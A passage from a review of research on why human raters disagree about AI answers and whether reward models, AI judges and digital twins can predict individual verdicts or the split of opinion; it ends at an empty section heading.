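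There are two reasons for caution. The researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, so part of the pattern may follow from how they defined ambiguity. Accepting an old label is also easier than choosing it again.

The four annotators also differed in how often they rejected their own labels. In the fitted model, an annotator one standard deviation steadier than the typical one rejects about 2 per cent of their own labels, and an annotator one standard deviation less steady rejects about 21 per cent. Four people are too few to estimate this spread well, but an average rate of self-agreement can still combine very steady raters with very unsteady ones.

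Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* to test whether a program could tell which of the four annotators had written a given label and explanation. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It was right 96 per cent of the time when given the average of 50 annotations by one person.

These people clearly had lasting habits, including in how they labeled. One annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others did, and another favored "contradiction". But the program's input also included the explanations, and the annotators differed in how long they made these and how often they used words such as "might". A person can have a recognizable way of writing and still be unsure which label to choose. The result shows that lasting differences exist, but it doesn't measure how much of the disagreement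 they cause.

### Ten causes of diverging preferences

The best-known evidence for preference pairs is Zhang and colleagues' list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. They developed it using 100 diverging pairs from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2.

| Class | Cause | What the raters could disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which reading of the request is right | 20% | 22% |
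| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Whether to use lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether the request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |
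| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and degenerate output | Whether a fault is present, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160 per cent because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program) is an example of underspecification, because both answers were reasonable ways to pretend. One was a first-person description of a robust and scalable server, and the other was a command prompt waiting for input.

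To check the categories, three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62. With 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, a frequency of about 40 per cent has a sampling error of 10 to 14 points, so the apparent difference in verbosity between the datasets could easily be due to chance.

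Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75 per cent of the disagreements. They conclude from this that most disagreement reflects individual taste.

### Taste or no settled preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues question the assumption that each rater has a preference to discover. They cite survey research in which results changed sharply once people could answer "I don't know". In other experiments, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher score. People also chose differently depending on whether they read about a 90 per cent survival rate or the equivalent 10 per cent mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that developers should find out whether raters have stable preferences before personalizing reward models to them.

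If all disagreement came from settled taste, the lasting share would be close to 100 per cent, and if raters had no lasting preferences of their own, it would be close to zero. Neither group claims either extreme, but a low agreement rate is compatible with both, so it can't resolve the dispute.

The taxonomy also can't show whether a disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters. In the necklace example, half the raters may always prefer the short answer, or every rater may prefer it when in a hurry and the long one otherwise. A coder who reads the pair will write "verbosity" in both cases, so a plausible reason for a split does not show that the same people would split the same way again.

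The coders also read only pairs on which raters had disagreed, so they could not tell whether large differences in length between the two answers are more common in those pairs than in pairs on which raters agreed. If such differences are about as common in both, length may have little to do with the disagreement.

The taxonomy weakens a third explanation, that most dissenting raters missed an obvious fault. Errors in the answers were a possible cause in only 14 and 24 per cent of the coded pairs, and most of the other pairs offered a choice between two defensible answers. But the error category leaves out raters' own mistakes, which the coders could not see.

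Ghafouri and colleagues have the advantage of repeated scores from the same people. These scores prove that some ratings do not reflect a settled view, but they can't be used to tell how common such ratings are. They were also scores for single answers rather than comparisons, and a person who can't decide between 50 and 100 for a greeting may still firmly prefer one of two essays.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend several tests of whether a verdict reflects a real preference: asking the same question again later, changing its wording, reversing the order of the answers, and checking whether the rater takes a consistent position on related items. These tests would reveal many unstable verdicts, but they would not cleanly separate raters who have preferences from those who don't. A person with a real but weak preference may choose the preferred answer only three times in four, and so may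 fail a single retest.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a disagreement is a matter of taste, because a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" may do so consistently. The formula counts this difference in interpretation as part of the lasting share, along with any uncorrected misunderstanding of the instructions. A measured share of 90 per cent would therefore show that most of the disagreement repeats, and so that a predictor could in principle learn it, but not that most of it is a matter of taste.

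### When several answers are acceptable

A rater may also have a clear view that the question doesn't allow them to express. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that people often find more than one answer acceptable, and that a forced choice makes one answer look preferred when none was. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence can be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia in its wider form was established.

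Twenty Malaysian participants judged AI answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and the same three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. They could accept any number of answers, including none. In 225 of the 321 sets of judgements (70 per cent), the participant accepted more than one answer. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants.

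Chua and colleagues call the answers that had majority support but didn't come first a "hidden consensus". The 79 per cent figure doesn't justify that name. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore reflects how readily participants accepted answers, not whether they agreed about which ones were acceptable. Their written explanations are better evidence that they had reasons, since some participants mentioned a practical or cultural consideration that the winning answer left out.

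The study does show that an answer can win without a clear preference among raters. On 41 per cent of the prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances, so any rule that keeps one answer has to break the tie. Under Chua and colleagues' rule, answer A won 57 prompts and answer B won 36, even though B had slightly more acceptances in total (220 compared with 212). The rule may have given ties to whichever answer came first.

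Some features of the study probably encouraged participants to accept several answers. Chua and colleagues told them there was no single correct answer, and the AI models sometimes produced similar, cautious responses where the researchers had wanted opposing ones. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose Malaysia because its cultural diversity makes the problem visible, and that 20 people can't represent the country.

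Raters who find two answers acceptable may still consistently prefer one, just as someone may be happy to eat either of two dishes and still order the same one every time. When raters must choose between two acceptable answers, the resulting disagreement is lasting if they follow a habit of their own, such as choosing the shorter answer, but occasion noise if they choose whichever answer happens to catch their attention. Chua and colleagues did not ask participants to choose a favourite or to judge the same answers again, so their data can't distinguish the two. A study could do so by asking raters which answers are acceptable, making them choose one, and repeating the choice a few weeks later. If most of the changed verdicts came from pairs in which both answers had been acceptable, the forced choice would explain much of the inconsistency.

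## Does knowing who the rater is make the verdict predictable?

Knowing who the rater is improves predictions only when it comes with information about how that person judges. Even then, it improves accuracy only on pairs where some raters disagree with the majority. Age, gender, race and education have added little in several studies. A person's earlier answers add more, at least when they concern similar questions.

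### When identity raises the ceiling

In the pool from the previous section, half the raters choose the first answer with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.35. A predictor that can't tell the two halves apart should always name the first answer, and will be right 65 per cent of the time. If it can tell them apart, it should name the second answer for the raters at 0.35, and will be right 95 per cent of the time for one half and 65 per cent for the other, or 80 per cent on average.

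Now suppose the two halves choose the first answer with probabilities 0.95 and 0.55. The first answer is still the best guess for every rater, so the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time with or without the rater's identity. The identity does improve its probabilities, because it can assign 95 per cent to some raters and 55 per cent to others instead of 75 per cent to all of them. One way to score these probabilities is by their average squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the rater chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. This error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1475 when the predictor has the rater's identity.

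The reduction of 0.04 is v, the variance between raters. In general, knowing each rater's probability lowers the squared error from m(1 − m) to m(1 − m) − v, so the proportional reduction equals the lasting share of the disagreement. That share is 40 per cent in the 0.95/0.35 pool and 21 per cent in the 0.95/0.55 pool, but accuracy improves only in the first. A study could therefore find large lasting differences between raters even when knowing who they are does not help predict more verdicts correctly.

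Even when groups of raters differ, knowing a rater's group often doesn't change the best prediction. If 70 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men prefer the first answer, the predictor should predict the first answer for both.

A rater's name alone contains no information about their tendencies, so a predictor also has to learn these from other data. If it had one earlier verdict from the same rater on the same pair, its best strategy in the 0.95/0.35 pool would be to repeat that verdict. This would match the rater's next verdict 72.5 per cent of the time, which is the pool's self-agreement. Three earlier verdicts would raise this to about 75 per cent. In practice, raters seldom judge a pair more than once, so a predictor has to infer their tendencies from verdicts on other pairs.

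### Demographic traits

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States gave about 147,000 ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, to predict each person's rating, using the same kind of output layer as a reward model. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

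When raters from the training data rated new texts, their demographic traits improved predictions a little and their identification numbers improved them much more. Adding the traits to the numbers made no substantial difference. For raters who were not in the training data, neither helped noticeably. The numbers could not have helped, because they did not appear in the training data. But if the model had learned how age or education affects ratings, the traits should have improved predictions for new raters too.

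Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic traits improved predictions most for raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, and gave no consistent benefit where many raters shared a combination. The likely explanation is that the model used rare combinations to identify individual raters. An evaluation that tests only raters the model saw in training can therefore make demographic information look more useful than it is.

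A 2023 paper by some of the same researchers also found that adding demographic traits to a rater's identification number did not improve predictions. But Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), whom Orlikowski and colleagues discuss, found that traits improved predictions of individual ratings, while identification numbers made them worse than predictions from text alone. The reason is unclear, although the datasets and model designs differed. Four broad traits also describe a person only crudely. In a 2024 study of labels for sexism, people's attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics.

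### Learning from a rater's own history

On average, each person had rated about 40 to 350 texts, depending on the dataset. The average was 50 or less in four of the five datasets, so a model can apparently learn something useful about a person from a few dozen ratings.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate version of a language model for each of four annotators. Each version imitated its annotator better than a general model given 50 of the same annotator's examples in its prompt. The imitation improved again after an extra round of training, in which each version learned to prefer its annotator's response over another annotator's equally valid response to the same item.

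However, a model can get better at imitating an annotator without getting better at predicting their verdicts. For judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers mainly paired responses that had the same label but different explanations. The extra training therefore taught the model more about how an annotator explains a label than about which label they pick.

Questionnaires are a cheaper source of information about raters. For *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang and colleagues gave ten people a 78-item questionnaire about their personality, empathy, trust in robots and similar traits, then tested whether these profiles helped AI models predict which of five robot actions each person would choose in a scene. People could choose several actions, so the score combines the overlap between the predicted and chosen sets with whether the prediction included at least one chosen action.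 The profiles raised the score from 59.8 to 65.7 per cent for Google's Gemma-3-12B and from 54.6 to 71.4 per cent for Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B model.

These gains are probably overstated. For every combination of person and model, the researchers reported whichever way of presenting the profile gave the best result. Picking the best of several results raises the score even if the profiles contain no useful information. The researchers also chose the ten people from a group of twenty because their questionnaire answers differed most, so profiles might improve predictions less for an ordinary group of raters.

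### Interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, collected a much richer record of each person. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults about their lives and their views on current issues, for about two hours each. The participants then completed a set of surveys and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the full interview transcript in a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

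The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' backgrounds and attitudes. The simulations gave the participant's original answer 68.85 per cent of the time, while the participants themselves repeated it 81.25 per cent of the time two weeks later. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 0.85, the source of the widely quoted figure of 85 per cent. That figure is easy to mistake for the share of answers the simulations got right, which was about 69 per cent.

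In a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview. The right-hand column below shows each accuracy divided by the participants' own rate of 79.5 per cent.

| Basis of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Relative to the participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
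| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| A model trained on participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer, with no information about the individual, already scores 75 per cent on the normalized scale. A more informative measure of a method is how much of the 20-point gap between this baseline and the participants' own consistency it closes. Demographic traits close about 5 per cent of the gap, the interview closes half, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds.

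The model predicted a participant's GSS answers about as well from their answers to other GSS questions as from the interview. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys may predict attitudes well because the questions and the predictions are of the same kind. The interviews contained the answer to about one GSS question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Much of each interview was unnecessary for this purpose, since removing 80 per cent of the transcript at random lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

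The same records did not help predict how people behaved in five economic games, in which they decided how to share or risk real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, with or without the interview, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21, so their choices were partly stable in ways the simulations missed. Park and colleagues think this happened because the simulated players tended to choose more like a rational player trying to earn as much as possible.

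### Why a normalized score of 100 per cent is not the ceiling

A normalized accuracy of 100 per cent means that a model matches a person's answer as often as the person does when asked again. A good predictor can exceed this because it can give the more likely answer every time. For the same reason, a model can match people more often than they match each other.

Suppose a person answers "yes" to some question with probability 0.8 every time. They give the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts "yes" is right with probability 0.80, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 118 per cent.

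If the more likely of two answers has probability c, the best possible normalized accuracy is

c / (c² + (1 − c)²).

The ceiling on the normalized score is 100 per cent for someone who always gives the same answer or who picks at random. It peaks at about 121 per cent when c is 0.71, so no single ceiling applies to every question.

The GSS questions have 3.7 options on average, so their limit is similar to the one for two options but has a different formula. The probability of repeating an answer is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the options. This sum is at least c², where c is now the probability of the most likely option, so c can't exceed the square root of self-agreement. With self-agreement of 79.5 per cent, a predictor that knows everything lasting about the participants could be right between 79.5 and 89.2 per cent of the time. The ceiling on the normalized scale is therefore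 between 100 and 112 per cent.

This range assumes that raters' tendencies stay the same and that they don't copy answers they remember. Copying could make the range too high. If raters really changed their minds, a predictor of their original answers might be able to do better than the range suggests.

Normalized scores can also rise because participants become less consistent. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 75 per cent if participants repeat 80 per cent of their answers, but 100 per cent if participants repeat only 60 per cent. Researchers should therefore always report raw accuracy alongside the normalized score.

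### Digital twins on familiar and new questions

A digital twin is a language model set up to imitate a particular person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building twins of 2,058 Americans, who each spent about 2.4 hours answering 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers held back the participants' answers to a set of classic experiments on judgement and a study of prices, and had the twins predict them. The twins' predictions were 71.7 per cent accurate, compared with 81.7 per cent for the participants' own repeat answers. The ratio of the two, called normalized accuracy, was about 88 per cent.

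These figures are not comparable with Park's, because they measure how close each prediction is to the person's answer, not just whether it matches exactly. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 scores 83 per cent if the person answered 5. Random guessing therefore scored 59.2 per cent, which is 72 per cent of the participants' own consistency. The twins scored a little over halfway between random guessing and the participants' repeat answers.

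*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used harder questions than that test and added a comparison with twins built from demographic traits alone. The team, which included several of the dataset's creators, invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article or apply for a job.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy (closeness) | Average correlation with people's answers |
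|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to demographic traits improved the twins' accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the correlations show that the added answers did make the twins better at ranking people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins identify who feels less in control.

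The twins also differed from each other less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated. Most of these results come from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

Park and colleagues report the opposite in their 2026 revision. Simulations that used both the interview and the survey answers matched the person 73 per cent of the time, while generic simulations did so 64 per cent of the time. A better language model may explain part of the contrast with Peng's results, but the questions probably matter too. Park's simulations had each participant's answers to other questions from the same survey, whereas Peng's twins were tested on studies designed to be new. Personal information seems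 to help most when it closely resembles what the model has to predict. Park's results for the economic games fit this explanation, since the newer model and the full personal record did not improve the predictions there.

### From survey answers to preference pairs

For a rater of AI answers, the closest equivalent would be a record of earlier verdicts on similar pairs. Survey results are only an indirect guide to how much such a record would help, because many GSS questions concern things people have known or thought about for years, such as their religion, work or political views, whereas a rater chooses quickly between two texts they have probably never seen before.

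Raters may also be less consistent than survey respondents, which would leave less to learn about each rater. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68 per cent of their choices after three days, whereas people repeated about 80 per cent of their General Social Survey answers after two weeks, even though many of the survey's questions have more options.

Few raters have long records in the public datasets. MultiPref averages about 200 verdicts per rater, more than in four of the five datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues used, but it has only about 200 raters. HelpSteer3-Preference has more than 6,400 raters but averages at most about 32 verdicts per rater. Interviews could supplement these records, but Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys and another $30 for the second round. New raters have no record, and demographic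 traits are a poor substitute for one.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that *Twin-2K-500* and similar benchmarks show how well a system predicts withheld answers, but not how much future data collection it could replace. For preference data, a direct test would use a rater's past verdicts to predict later ones on new pairs, and compare the result with a model that sees only the two answers. It would need to score the predicted probabilities as well as the accuracy, because accuracy alone would miss any improvement on pairs where all the raters are likely to prefer the same answer.

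## Do reward models and AI judges predict the split of opinion or only the favourite?

Reward models and AI judges mostly predict the favourite. Training on every rater's verdict rewards a model for correctly predicting how likely raters are to prefer each response, but ordinary reward models barely distinguish pairs of responses that divide people from pairs on which people agree. AI judges can roughly forecast the split, especially if the prompt asks for it directly.

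### What log loss rewards

Reward models usually learn by minimising log loss. For a single verdict, this is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to that verdict. If a share p of the pool prefers answer A and the model gives A a probability of q, the average loss per verdict is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), so the loss is lowest when q equals p. The loss at that point, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is the entropy of the verdicts. It is 0 when raters are unanimous and 0.69 when they are evenly divided. No model can achieve a lower loss than this entropy without information about the rater or the occasion.

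Suppose that 70 per cent of raters prefer A. A model that predicts 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.61, the lowest possible, while a model that predicts 0.99 has a loss of 1.39. Both models pick A as the favourite and are right 70 per cent of the time, so they have the same accuracy. By log loss, 0.99 is much worse than always predicting 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. Any prediction above about 0.86 is also worse than 0.5.

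If people split 70:30 in favour of response A on many pairs, and the dataset keeps only the majority verdict of five raters, the label is A for 84 per cent of those pairs. A model trained on these labels minimises its loss by giving A a probability of 0.84, so it learns how likely A is to win a five-person vote rather than what share of people prefer it.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry models on either vote shares or majority labels. After training on PersonalLLM, a dataset of some 40,000 comparisons, the vote-share model was right on 59.2 per cent of the pairs in a benchmark called PPE-P, and the majority-label model on 59.5 per cent. Their log losses were 0.73 and 1.25 respectively, so training on majority labels made the probabilities far worse without reducing accuracy. Even the vote-share model was overconfident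 on this benchmark, since answering 50 per cent every time would have given a loss of 0.69.

### Reward models and judges on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify the pairs on which raters disagree. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B separately on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either combined labels or every rater's verdict, and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Some were Bradley-Terry models, and others, trained only on HelpSteer2, predicted the 1-to-5 score that raters gave each answer.

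Training on every verdict made the models less confident whether or not raters agreed. On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the average probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave its own favourite fell from 0.79 to 0.67. On pairs that most raters called a tie, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. A model that becomes less confident in general may get the odds right on average without identifying the pairs that divide people.

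For pairs of answers with different levels of rater agreement, the table shows how far apart, on average, a reward model trained on combined labels scored the two answers. It also shows how often an AI judge with a widely used prompt named a winner instead of a tie.

| How raters judged the pair | Score gap (HelpSteer2) | AI judge named a winner (MultiPref) | AI judge named a winner (HelpSteer2) |
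|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a favourite | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred opposite answers | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The score gap was only about 15 per cent smaller on the most disputed pairs than on pairs with a clear favourite. The AI judge named a winner about equally often on both kinds of pair. Zhang and colleagues report that gaps on disputed pairs resembled those on agreed pairs even in models trained on every verdict.

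A forecast of how opinion splits would be more useful than a verdict that names a favourite or declares a tie. If a judge must give a single verdict and 60 per cent of people prefer one answer, it should name that answer. Some researchers argue that an ideal judge would call disputed pairs ties, but this seems doubtful, partly because a tie would also hide whether the two answers are similar or divide people.

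The concern about bias is stronger. When raters disagreed on MultiPref pairs in which one answer complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. A model that refuses whenever some users would want it to would lose points on these prompts, even though some raters preferred the refusal.

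Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether reward models can detect strong disagreement among raters, treating a small gap between two answers' scores as a sign of it. They report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary reward models, including two much larger public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, which means that gaps tended to be larger on disputed pairs. This may be because people can strongly prefer opposite answers only if the answers differ noticeably, and noticeable differences also tend to produce large score gaps.

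### Rewards as distributions

Zhang and colleagues then built a reward model that predicts a bell curve for each answer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, instead of a single score. The model treats each rater's opinion of an answer as a draw from its curve. The rater's verdict on a pair of answers, A and B, depends on the difference between the two draws. If the size of the difference is less than 0.5, the verdict is a tie. Between 0.5 and 1.5 it is a slight preference, and above that a strong one. Training adjusts the curves so that the predicted shares of these verdicts match the raters' actual verdicts as closely as possible.

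For example, suppose two answers have the same mean and the draws are independent. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92 per cent of raters will call the pair a tie and nearly all the rest will have a slight preference. If both are 2, it predicts 14 per cent ties, 26 per cent slight preferences and 60 per cent strong preferences, with both kinds of preference split equally between the answers. These predictions distinguish a pair that is nearly equal in quality from one that divides people.

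A rater who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other, so during training Zhang and colleagues assumed a higher correlation between the draws for the two answers when more raters had called the pair a tie. To find disputed pairs, they looked for pairs whose standard deviations were large relative to the gap between the means.

On MultiPref, this model's AUROC was 0.615, compared with 0.458 for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, its AUROC was 0.582, compared with 0.648 for a different model. That model predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 and identifies divisive answers by multiplying the probabilities of a 1 and a 5.

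The bell-curve model predicted 66.4 per cent of MultiPref verdicts correctly, barely more than the majority-trained Bradley-Terry model's 66.3 per cent. A model can therefore get better at recognising disagreement without getting better at predicting the favourite. The improvement in recognising disagreement is modest, though. At an AUROC of 0.615, a model comparing a disputed pair with an agreed one still ranks the agreed pair as more disputed 38 per cent of the time.

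### Nearly equal or divided?

The bell-curve model could learn from ties and strong preferences, but many datasets record only which answer the rater chose. In the example above, raters forced to choose would split 50:50 on both pairs, so the choices on a single pair can't show whether the answers are nearly equal or raters are divided.

Fang and colleagues analyse this problem. If opinions of each answer follow a bell curve and are independent, then

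P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A gap of 1 between the means, with standard deviations of 1, gives 76 per cent. A gap of 10 with standard deviations of 10 gives the same 76 per cent. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation in the model by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Choices alone therefore can't fix the scale of the disagreement, however many there are. A single pair is even less informative, because its odds are one number and the model has to work out a gap and two standard deviations from it.

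Their solution adds two labels for each answer, which they call anchors, recording whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds are enough to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the answer's curve. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84 per cent chance of passing the low one and a 16 per cent chance of passing the high one, its curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 60 and 40 per cent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is almost 4, because opinions often fall below the low threshold or above the high one.

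Fang and colleagues trained models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3-Preference and PersonalLLM, and report that the anchored models were generally more accurate and better calibrated than the others. With Llama-3.2-3B as the base model and MultiPref as the training data, the best anchored version was right on 82.1 per cent of the pairs in the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 73.2 per cent for a bell-curve model without anchors and 71.7 per cent for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. Results on PPE-P were less consistent. After training on MultiPref, one anchored version was right on 58.2 per cent of pairs, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3 per cent. After training on HelpSteer3-Preference, the same version scored 61.4 per cent and the Bradley-Terry model 60.9 per cent.

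These gains are hard to attribute to a better model of disagreement. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, so they gave the anchored models information about quality that the other models didn't have, which alone could improve accuracy.

The proof also assumes that the anchor labels reflect the same varying opinions as the raters' choices. In the experiments, each answer had one overall AI score, which doesn't directly show how much people differ. The model's learned standard deviations may partly reflect how hard it is to predict the AI score from the text. The benchmarks measured accuracy and calibration, not whether the model predicted large standard deviations for the answers that divide people. The anchors would fit the theory better if several people labelled each answer good, acceptable or bad.

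### Asking AI judges for the split

Developers can also ask an AI judge what share of people would prefer an answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared this with asking for the most likely verdict ten times and counting the answers. They tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, hate speech and emotion labels. Asking for the share gave a smaller average error in over 90 per cent of comparisons, but repeated sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

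Step-by-step reasoning usually improved the forecasts of ordinary chat models. But models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse than chat models on items with strong disagreement, winning only 18 per cent of comparisons. Making them reason for longer did not reliably help. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs. Those from the reasoning models usually treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while those from the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account. The reasoning models all came from the DeepSeek-R1 family, so newer ones may behave differently.

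Disagreement about chatbot answers was hard to predict. On an ordinary sample of HelpSteer2 pairs, the correlation between predicted and measured disagreement was at most 0.23, compared with 0.46 for hate speech. Each pair had only a few verdicts, so the measured disagreement was noisy, and even a perfect predictor would have scored well below 1.

Ni and colleagues also trained small language models on the human labels. On the HelpSteer2 pairs with strong disagreement, the better one missed the raters' vote share by 9 points on average, while the best prompted model missed it by 18. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that human labels are valuable for this task, because answering 50 per cent every time would do about as well, missing a three-to-two vote by 10 points. On the ordinary sample, the same small model's forecasts of disagreement had almost no correlation with the actual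 disagreement.

#### Training a judge on votes

A judge can learn to forecast the split even if each training pair has only one verdict. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that a judge scored by either log loss or squared error does best by reporting the true odds. They fine-tuned two small models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, using either 5,000 prompts with ten votes each or 50,000 prompts with one vote each. Both sets had 50,000 votes, but the single votes worked better, probably because they covered more prompts.

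For Gemma, the average squared error between predicted and actual vote shares was 0.126 when the model simply stated a probability. It fell to 0.076 after training with squared error on single votes, and to 0.093 after training with log loss. Two scoring rules can therefore give different results in practice even though, in theory, reporting the true probability is the best strategy under both. Even an error of 0.076 means predictions were typically off by about 28 percentage points, and only a small part of that comes from estimating each actual vote share from ten votes.

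Much of the improvement was also possible without retraining the model. The probabilities Gemma assigned to the words "A" and "B" had an error of 0.116. Scaling them all towards 50 per cent by one fixed factor reduced the error to 0.084 without changing any of the favourites. Much of the original error therefore came from general overconfidence rather than a failure to recognise which pairs were disputed.

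Few datasets have enough human verdicts per pair, so Li and colleagues simulated the votes in this experiment by telling Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, to adopt randomly chosen personas. The results show that a small model can partly learn the spread of a larger model's simulated votes, but the experiment did not test how well it can forecast disagreement between people.

#### Predicting individuals and adding them up

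Another approach is to predict each rater's verdict and then combine the predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted both the distribution of labels and individual raters' labels. It covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and natural language inference, but not preferences between AI answers. The three best teams all calculated the distribution from their predictions for individuals. One of them predicted each rater's labels by showing a language model examples of that rater's earlier labels (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*).

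The results varied between datasets. For irony, the best forecast missed the annotators' vote share by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave the same distribution every time. The best system also got 28.9 per cent of individual labels wrong, only slightly fewer than the 31.6 per cent for always giving the most common label. Errors were much lower on the inference dataset, *VariErr NLI*, at 12.4 per cent compared with 34.5, but the leading systems used its four annotators' written explanations, which raters of chatbot answers rarely provide. Leonardelli and colleagues also acknowledge that every annotator in the test data was also in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new people.

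The organisers consider log loss counterintuitive and instead scored distributions by their distance from the observed vote shares. When panels are small, a system can improve its score on this measure by forecasting a larger majority than the true one. If 70 per cent of a large pool would call a reply ironic and five people from that pool vote, the forecast with the smallest expected distance is 80 per cent, because the median result is four votes to one.

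### A judge's own inconsistency

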